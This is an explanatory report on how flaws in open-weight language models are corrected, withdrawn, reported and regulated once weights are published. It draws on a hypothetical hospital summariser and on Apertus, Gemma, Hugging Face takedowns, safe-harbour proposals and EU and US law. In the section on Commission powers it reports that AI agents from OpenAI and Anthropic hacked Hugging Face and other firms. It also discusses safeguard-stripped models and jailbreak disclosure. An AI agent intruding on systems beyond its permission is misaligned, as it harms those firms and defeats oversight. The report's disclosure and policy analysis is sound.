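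Changing the model card is the easiest response, and for an older model it may be the only one. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that, as models on Hugging Face age, their developers change the weights less and the documentation and settings more. A new warning, like the one Ai2 gave OLMo about legal advice, helps a hospital that is still choosing a model, but a hospital that installed WardNotes last year has little reason to read the card again.

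An advisory sent to mailing lists or the trade press can reach some of those existing users. It should identify the affected files by their hashes, explain how to test for the fault, and tell users what to do in the meantime, such as checking summaries against pharmacy records.

A corrected version takes longer because the software company has to publish it, the volunteer has to compress it, and the hospital has to test it in case something else has changed. If the fault had begun in Llama, Meta would have had to fix that model first, and the software company would then have had to repeat its fine-tuning.

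A filter would avoid most of these steps. The company could publish a small program that compares the allergies in a patient's notes with those in the summary and alerts the clinician if the summary omits one. The program would work with the old model, the compressed copy and the corrected version, although each hospital would still have to install it.

### A formula for the reach of a correction

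The share of users that a correction reaches is:

R = h × a × u

Here *h* is the share of users who hear about the correction, *a* is the share of those users who can update, and *u* is the share of users able to update who do so. If half of users hear about the correction, 60% of those can update, and half of those who can update do, R is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%.

Because the shares multiply, the smallest one usually offers the most room for improvement. Raising a share from 80% to 100% increases the reach by a quarter, while raising one from 20% to 40% doubles it.

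The shares also differ between groups of users. In this example, with invented numbers, 1,000 organisations use WardNotes.

| How they get the model | Organisations | Hear of it | Able to update | Do update | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's page, leaving an email address | 300 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 108 |
| The volunteer's compressed copy | 500 | 20% | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| A service that runs the model for them | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 200 |

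The correction reaches 338 organisations, or about 34%. The figure in the last row holds only if the service installs the new version for all its customers at once. Otherwise, the total falls to 138.

Suppose the volunteer compresses the corrected version and puts a warning on the old page, and that 40% of the volunteer's users hear about it and 90% of those can update. The number corrected in that group then rises from 30 to 108, a gain of 78. If the company instead persuaded every registered organisation that has heard of the correction and can install it to do so, the gain would be only 72, and this would take much more work than sending the volunteer one message.

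Nobody has published these shares for a real model. The formula also assumes that users want the correction. If the flaw is that a model helps people build weapons, *u* is close to zero for the people who matter most, those who want to build them.

### Apertus and the filter that didn't arrive

Apertus is a family of open models from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers planned from the start for one kind of correction, responding to requests to delete personal data, and wanted anyone running Apertus to be able to act on those requests too. *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the model's use policy, which promised a regularly updated file of hashes to use as an output filter. The policy strongly advised users to download and apply the filter every six months.

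For a filter of this kind, the developers could hash each name they have to remove and publish only the hashes. The operator's software would then hash each name in the model's answers and delete any name whose hash is on the list. This would work with old weights and wouldn't openly publish anyone's name. But the filter would miss names spelled differently, because their hashes would be different, and someone could hash a whole directory of names to find out who had asked for deletion. Deleting text also wouldn't help with WardNotes, where the problem is that text is missing.

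The developers haven't provided the filter. On the page for the first release, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, they tell users that none is available yet and ask them to check back regularly. They published version 1.5 on 14 July 2026, according to AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026). Its model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, doesn't offer one either. The developers now plan to handle deletion requests by filtering their training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year. They advise users to download the latest weights every six months.

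New weights may not remove the personal data either. The developers made version 1.5 by training the original Apertus further, so filtering the later data doesn't necessarily erase what the model had already learned. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has acquired it. A developer that replaces a model to remove personal data should also publish test results showing that the new version no longer reveals it.

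Installing new weights is also more work than downloading a list. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes several users of the first version. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and the news outlet Bajour runs it locally to prepare political news. Bajour is also making its tools available to other newsrooms, which would depend on Bajour to update the tools. Researchers who have built medical models on Apertus would have to repeat their own training to benefit from a correction.

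When Apertus 1.5 came out, the standard releases of two common programs for running models didn't support it, so users had to install modified versions from the developers. Someone else therefore published *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion that works with standard software. The conversion makes the new model easier to adopt, but it is a separate derivative that its maker would have to update after each official release.

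Companies that run models for customers can also be slow to switch. On 29 September 2026, eleven weeks after version 1.5 came out, the German company Gosign was still offering the weights from September 2025. Its catalogue entry, *Apertus*, listed version 1.5 as the developer's current model, so Gosign knew about the update. It may have been waiting for better software support or testing the new version. One example can't establish how common such delays are, but it shows that a company may know about a correction and still not adopt it promptly.

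The Swiss AI Initiative could email some users about a serious flaw, if its privacy policy allows it, because people must share an email address and username before downloading version 1.5. These details are much more useful than the scrambled codes in Hugging Face's download log, but they cover only direct downloads. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) points out that Hugging Face doesn't require derivatives, or even exact copies, to keep the original's registration step. It suggests that the platform automatically check for similar models and enforce registration for them. That would make contact lists more complete, but the platform would also have to pass warnings on to people who had registered with someone else.

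### Withdrawing WizardLM 2 and Gemma

In 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Microsoft acted about as fast as a developer reasonably could, but several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concludes that nobody can now remove the model from the internet.

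Withdrawing a model is still useful. The UK AI Security Institute says that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, and that offering a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. People who only want a working model will usually take the newest one they can find.

A developer withdrawing a model would do better to remove the weights but leave the model's page up, because existing users would look there for a warning. The page should give the reason for the withdrawal, the hashes of the affected files and a link to the replacement. Researchers who need the old version to check earlier results could ask the developer for it.

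In autumn 2025, Google's Gemma model generated made-up criminal allegations against the US senator Marsha Blackburn, along with links to news articles that didn't exist. Google then removed Gemma, but only from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. The company said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and hadn't meant people to ask it factual questions (Fortune, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*, 2025).

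Closing AI Studio access stopped people from casually asking Gemma such questions there, but it had no effect on downloaded copies. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office made this point in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), saying that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. The senator also said that over 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that figure probably counts downloads rather than people.

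She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could do this only for the models it hosted. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, didn't invent allegations when asked the same question. This suggests that Google could reduce the problem in a future Gemma, but developers using the current one would still have to replace it or add their own checks.

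### Takedowns by Hugging Face

A hosting platform can remove a model even if its uploader objects. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face can take down content or suspend accounts that break its rules, and users can appeal by email. Anyone can report a model through a menu on its page, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that this opens a public discussion, so dangerous details should go in a private report.

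Hugging Face can act quickly when a violation is clear. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* describes a model containing code that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the researchers' report. The researchers also contacted Amazon's cloud division, which hosted the attacker's server, and Amazon took action against it. Shutting down such a server can protect even people who have already downloaded the file, because the malicious code needs to connect to it. This doesn't help with a model that gives dangerous answers, since it can do so without connecting to a server.

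Takedowns are harder to apply consistently when the problem is a model's behaviour. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. But *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that other models from the same uploader stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 derivative advertised as refusing only 7.5% of harmful requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

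Hugging Face's policy bans making or sharing models intended to damage systems, break into them or generate malware. Security professionals also use models without safeguards to investigate vulnerabilities, so the platform can't treat every model without safeguards as a violation. But if it judges models mainly by their uploaders' descriptions, someone can keep the same weights online by writing a blander description. Testing the most downloaded models would be a better basis for decisions, but would cost more.

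Taking down a model leaves its copies in place, including any on other sites such as Ollama's model library. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study by 10a Labs, found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other users had published 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. These numbers are approximate because the team used a language model to sort the entries and didn't check its accuracy.

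However, three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, so a platform can remove many more copies by dealing with the largest repackagers than by pursuing the original uploaders one at a time. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, though Garcia and colleagues say copies of its files persist elsewhere. If a few accounts also repackage most ordinary models, a developer with a corrected version should contact those accounts first.

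### What licences can enforce

If a company breaks the licence, the developer can ask it to stop using the model, ask a platform to remove a derivative, or go to court. But a hospital that keeps running a faulty version of WardNotes usually hasn't broken any terms. A licence could require users to install corrections, but the developer would still have to find out who hadn't done so.

Terms can also get lost when people share copies. Apertus comes with a use policy and Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use and share a model freely. A contributor to the discussion in *Apertus* argues that someone who receives an unmodified copy under Apache 2.0 doesn't have to accept the use policy, even if the person who shared it did. This is one person's reading, not a court ruling. If it is right, anyone who gets Apertus this way can ignore the whole policy, including its advice about the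 filter.

Platforms sometimes enforce licence terms themselves. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that imitated Xi's singing voice. The co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software behind the model, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. A platform can act much faster than a court, but a developer can't count on it to treat similar cases alike.

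Licence enforcement works best against a business that the original model's developer can identify and locate, and that has something to lose. It can stop a company from selling a derivative that the developer has asked it to withdraw.

### Export controls and their chokepoints

Governments can restrict exports of technology as well as physical goods. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), an analysis published by Lawfare in September, uses this episode to introduce the harder case of published weights.

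The order took effect because every customer depended on Anthropic's servers. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted it nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. The article argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere.

If OpenAI received the same order for gpt-oss, it could close its download page but couldn't switch off copies people had already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at "chokepoints", where a few organisations control what many others can do. The most effective chokepoint is the developer, before it publishes the weights. After publication, a government can pressure hosting platforms and companies that run the model for customers. These measures would mainly stop people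 who lack the skill or hardware to run the model themselves.

The US government has been reluctant to control published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that a January 2025 export rule covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded any weights that developers had released publicly. Requiring a licence before publication could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends free-speech safeguards in any licensing system.

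Restrictions imposed after a model is published can also hinder corrections. If a government bars a platform from distributing a model to foreign users, a hospital abroad that already has the faulty version may be unable to download the repaired one. An order should therefore allow people to obtain security and safety fixes, and let the developer keep publishing warnings. Platforms need a similar exception when they suspend a developer's account, because they may otherwise remove the only page where the model's users could learn about a flaw.

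### Why private copies remain out of reach

All these measures work through a download page, someone else's server or an organisation that can receive an order, and the hospital's copy can run without any of the three. A developer could supply software that checks for a valid licence each time it starts, but the computer's owner could run the same weights with a different program.

A government can seize a computer or order its owner to delete a model, but it has to find the copy first, and a successful seizure removes only that copy.

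A hospital can make itself easier to reach. When it installs a model, it can record the file's hash and its parent models, register with the developer if possible, and make one staff member responsible for checking each source for warnings every month. It should also keep its test of 200 invented patients. When a corrected version arrives, staff can rerun the test and find out within a day whether the new model still leaves out allergies.

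## Rewards, legal protection and legal duties

The nurse who noticed the missing allergy has already corrected the summary and has other patients to look after. Reporting the error would take time, might get no answer, and could reveal a breach of the model's licence. Developers can encourage reports with rewards and legal protection. Governments have mostly placed duties on developers instead, some of which are hard to fulfil when the model runs on other people's computers.

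### Why people stay silent

Finding out where to send a report can take a lot of effort. Longpre and colleagues, who built FLARE-AI, note that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced researchers. They think this contributes to the habit of posting jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. According to Stanford CRFM, many researchers don't report the flaws they find, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

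The likely reward is small. If about 6% of reports earned an award, as at Meta in 2024, and each award were Meta's $500 minimum, the average payment per report would be $30. Serious flaws earn more and skilled testers have better odds, but the hospital's report wouldn't qualify. Someone who receives no money may get no public credit either, especially if the developer fixes the flaw without announcing it.

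A developer can also reject a valid report. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that when a software company does this, the reporter can only publish the problem and campaign for recognition. A language model developer can also reply that the examples fall within the model's normal error rate, a claim outsiders may be unable to check.

Some people fear legal action or losing their account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms banned much of the testing needed to find flaws. They reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator produced plagiarised images. Such suspensions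 can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Other researchers chose milder topics or shared their findings only with close contacts.

This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who test AI models. It leaves out anyone the risks deterred entirely, so it can't show how often people stay silent and may understate the problem.

### Appeals, safe harbour and a coordination centre

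Cattell and colleagues would give reporters a right of appeal. Their process, "coordinated flaw disclosure", has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a model card that states what the model is for, how well it should perform, and which known faults the developer can't or won't fix in the next year.
2. The reporter submits one or more prompts, along with the answers that the model should not have given.
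3. The developer checks whether the examples support the report and contradict the card. It can reject the report or ask for more data.
4. The reporter can appeal against a rejection to an independent panel.
5. After a report succeeds, the developer keeps the examples and regularly reruns them, in case a later version brings the fault back.

If a developer objects that the reporter's examples are unrepresentative, the panel could examine the developer's confidential data without publishing it. This would matter less for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and repeat the test. Most disputes would probably be about what the developer had promised. Cattell and colleagues accept that some developers promise very little. For example, Mistral published a base model for others to fine-tune, with a model card that had too little detail for this process.

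To limit this problem, they would extend a card to cover any "common use", meaning one that a set share of users or number of deployments had adopted. The developer of an open-weight model knows neither figure, so it would need indirect evidence. A hundred public derivatives that summarise medical notes should be enough to make that task a common use, regardless of the card's wording.

A safe harbour addresses testers' fear of punishment. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for developers. Under the legal one, a developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith, and waives any terms that forbid the testing. Under the technical one, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, and to offer an appeal if it does. In return, testers report flaws promptly, avoid other people's private data, and keep dangerous details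 confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The most important condition is that the developer can't be the only judge of good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

Criminals could call themselves researchers, but under the proposal, protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but a provider often has to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows who is behind it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. That could work for academics, but would do little for people outside research, such as nurses.

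The paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes combining legal protection with rewards and a way to distribute reports. In its announcement of the paper, Stanford CRFM recommends bounties for safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security bugs. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to the affected developers, hosting platforms, application makers and government agencies. The centre would set a date for telling the public about sensitive flaws.

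Recipients could subscribe to the reports they need. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the example of Meta following the tag "Llama 3.3" while a government agency follows "Impacts: Cybersecurity". Subscriptions would be particularly useful for open-weight models because users could subscribe too. If the hospital subscribed to the tags for WardNotes and Llama 3.1, it would receive warnings even though neither developer knew about the hospital. Someone would have to tag each report with the right parent models, and the centre would have to withhold dangerous details from ordinary subscribers.

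### What open-weight developers offer now

Meta, OpenAI and Google all publish open-weight models and run bounty programmes, which mainly cover security problems. Google's AI programme divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them, according to Longpre and colleagues' survey for FLARE-AI. The programme sends reports of prohibited content to a separate channel. The independent 0din programme also covers several open-weight developers.

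Legal protection is narrower than these programmes suggest. In March 2024, Meta's safe harbour covered only security research, and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the safe harbour proposal, which shows that outside pressure can change a company's policy. OpenAI's new wording still left some doubt about which activities qualified.

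Some developers have since also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta declined to sign, PPC Land reported.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in a copy hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets rules for the most advanced models. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can delay publication for at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

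This protection is stronger than one left to a company's sole discretion, but it covers fewer people. The rule appears in a passage about evaluators who apply to the company for access, and it applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk". Someone who downloads a small model and tests it without asking can't rely on it.

Neither the FLARE-AI survey nor the 2024 safe harbour proposal covers DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, so anyone who tests those companies' models has to check each company's current terms.

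### Testing a copy on one's own computer

Testers can avoid the most common punishment, losing an account, by running an open-weight model locally. Longpre and colleagues observed that this was one reason researchers favoured Llama. However, testers still face legal risks.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without permission. It would be hard to use against someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine. It would be easier to use if that person tried the same attack on the hospital's server, because the hospital owns that system and Meta can't give permission on its behalf. A tester who rents a server also has to follow the cloud company's rules, and the company can suspend the account.

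The licence still applies on a private computer, and so does Llama 4's ban on bypassing safeguards, even for testing. Meta might end a person's right to use the model after a breach, and could sue if they kept using it. Llama 2's licence ended a person's access if they used the model's answers in certain intellectual property lawsuits. Meta is unlikely to discover a private test on its own, so a tester's greatest legal risk may come from reporting what they found.

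A derivative can have several owners with different terms. A promise by Meta not to sue people for testing Llama wouldn't bind the company behind WardNotes. Each developer should therefore add a clause to its licence or use policy that allows people to bypass safeguards for good-faith testing on their own systems. The clause would add very little risk, because malicious users already ignore the ban on bypassing safeguards.

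No developer can protect testers from criminal law. In some places, generating certain content, particularly images, is a crime even when done as a test. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this is a policy, not a law. Its definition of such research also covers only security flaws, so it may not help someone whose test for harmful content breaks the law. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidance and, where necessary, write protection into law.

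### The EU exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which is usually the organisation that develops it and makes it available in the EU under its own name. Providers include foreign companies that offer a model for download. A developer that uploads its model to a platform such as Hugging Face remains the provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

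The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties that providers normally have under the law. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to open-source models. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that foreign developers of these models don't need a representative in the EU.

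To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under an open-source licence. The licence can include proportionate safety restrictions, but not a ban on commercial use or a limit based on the number of users. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so Llama should not qualify.

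The developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model in certain ways. Charging for updates can count, which is a good reason to provide safety fixes for free. Collecting personal data from people who download the model can also count, unless the developer uses the data only for security and not for profit. A developer that asks for email addresses to send safety warnings should therefore not use them for marketing.

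Weights alone don't show what a model is bad at, although the exemption is based on the assumption that an open model is already transparent. A company that builds on a model covered by the Code can ask for its documentation and should normally receive it within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The developer of an exempt open-source model doesn't have to provide this documentation, so a hospital supplier that builds on the model may have to run its own tests to find the model's limits.

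The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Recital 104* confirms that an open licence doesn't exempt such a model. The Act presumes that a model has this level of ability if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, although it can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

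The training time for gpt-oss-120b, 2.1 million chip-hours, gives a rough idea of where that threshold lies. If each chip could perform 10^15 calculations a second and achieved 40% of that in practice, the total was:

2,100,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the threshold. The official figure could be higher because the Commission also counts some work this estimate leaves out, such as generating artificial training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, well above the threshold. Meta released that model before August 2025, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

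The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the threshold up to date. If the Commission raises it, more open-weight models will keep the exemption.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes responsible

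The Act doesn't specify who is responsible for a fine-tuned model, so the Commission has published guidelines. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

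WardNotes is far below this limit. Suppose its developer trained it on 50,000 clinical notes of 2,000 tokens each and went through them three times, for a total of 300 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Since the two models are the same size, the computing power used to train them is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. To become a provider, WardNotes's developer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, nearly 17,000 times as many as it used.

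If the modifier can't find out how much computing power the original model took, a fixed limit applies. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives this limit as a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The fixed limit can be much stricter than one based on the original's computing power. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 calculations but never published the figure, a modifier would reach the limit after using less than half a percent of that amount.

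The amount of computing power used to modify a model doesn't reliably show how dangerous the result is. Someone who removes a model's safeguards with a few dozen examples uses far less computing power than the WardNotes company but may create a much more dangerous model. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous change as significant. However, it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle when a modifier becomes a provider.

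A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model poses a systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models. A company that sells a product built on someone else's model may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, even if it never changes the weights.

### Monitoring a model on other people's computers

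Under the Code, developers of models with systemic risk must keep gathering information about those models after release. The safety chapter lists 11 methods as examples.

| Where the information comes from | Methods in the Code |
|---|---|
| People who come forward | User feedback, reporting channels (which can be anonymous), incident forms, bug bounties, conversations with affected groups, information about breaches of the use policy |
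| Public sources and outside research | Community tests and leaderboards, watching code sites, malware and forums, support for researchers |
| The developer's own servers | Logs of prompts and answers, analysed in ways that protect privacy |
| Features that outsiders can't see | Checks on hidden reasoning, for example |

An open-weight developer can use the nine methods in the first two rows without observing any users. It can keep logs only for copies of the model it runs itself, and the last method is meant mainly for closed models.

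Six of the 11 methods depend on people submitting reports. A developer could set up a form, a bounty and an email address and still receive no reports, because users don't know about them or fear breaking the licence. Signatories must take the 11 methods into account, but they don't have to use them all. The Commission should therefore ask how many reports a developer received and what it did with them, as well as whether it has a form.

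Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers of open-weight models can provide some of this access through a public download. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Code encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release and on telling downstream users about the risks.

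### Deadlines for serious incidents

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The deadline depends on the harm the model led to, directly or indirectly.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
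| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the events that led to it, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

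The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. Suppose a patient dies on 1 March after a summary written by the model leaves out an allergy. The hospital links the death to the summary and tells its software supplier on 20 March, and the supplier tells the developer on 2 April. The developer's report is due by 12 April, six weeks after the death. If the supplier never tells the developer, the developer may never have a deadline.

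Signatories must tell users and downstream companies how to report an incident. They must also look for incidents themselves in other sources, such as news stories, police reports, social media and incident databases. If a hospital submits its case to a public database, the developer may also find it there.

The final report must include the prompts that led to the harm, as far as the developer knows them. If the hospital can't share a patient's notes, the developer can record that it lacks this information. A test with invented patients, like the one the hospital already has, could help the developer find the cause without using anyone's records.

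None of these deadlines would apply to WardNotes. By a standard estimate, Meta used about 7 × 10^23 calculations to train Llama 3.1 8B, far below the threshold for systemic risk. The software company isn't the provider of a general-purpose model either. Article 73 of the Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, which can include medical products, but someone would first have to establish that the hospital's software is high-risk.

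### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, get access to their models for testing, and require them to reduce risks. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

*Article 93* also allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since nobody can recall the hospital's copy, the Commission could achieve more by asking for a public warning, a corrected version and direct messages to registered users. If a model has systemic risk, the Commission can hold formal talks with its provider and legally bind the provider to any promises it makes to reduce that risk.

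The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers on published weights. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open its first investigations in December. These would concern OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, rather than models that anyone can download.

Companies that build on a model can ask the European Commission to look into the model's developer. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that they must identify themselves, show why they qualify, and give reasons for believing that the developer broke the rules. The WardNotes company could use this channel if it sells a product built on Llama, but a hospital that only uses the product could not.

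The Commission also runs an anonymous whistleblower tool for some people with a professional connection to an organisation that provides or uses AI. A nurse might be eligible, but the tool is for suspected breaches of the Act that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. Missing allergies might not be such a breach, so the nurse would still need an ordinary way to report the fault.

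### California, New York and US federal policy

Two US states have passed laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models with systemic risk, usually above 10^25 calculations | Models above 10^26 calculations | Large developers of the most advanced models |
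| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The developer learns of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Developers must publish a report about a new model's abilities and intended uses before releasing it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An open-weight developer can meet these requirements without observing how people use its models.

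SB 53's duty to report incidents is much narrower than the EU's. It mainly covers catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers injuries that follow from the theft of a model's weights or from a loss of control over the model. One patient's death after a bad summary would not normally count. Llama 3.1 405B would also fall outside the law, because Meta trained it with less than half the computing power that SB 53 sets as its threshold.

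SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to let members of the public report critical incidents, so the state can learn about an incident involving an open-weight model even if the developer doesn't. The law also protects certain employees of the developer who warn about catastrophic risks, but this protection doesn't extend to people who use its models.

New York's shorter deadline makes little difference if the developer never hears about the incident. Neither state can order a developer to hand over logs of conversations on private computers, because the developer doesn't have them. Both states can require developers to plan for misuse before release and to report what they later learn.

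Federal policy has been favourable to open models and less so to state regulation. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish open-weight models. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The flaw-reporting bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would not require anyone to report flaws, because reporting to its national database would be voluntary.
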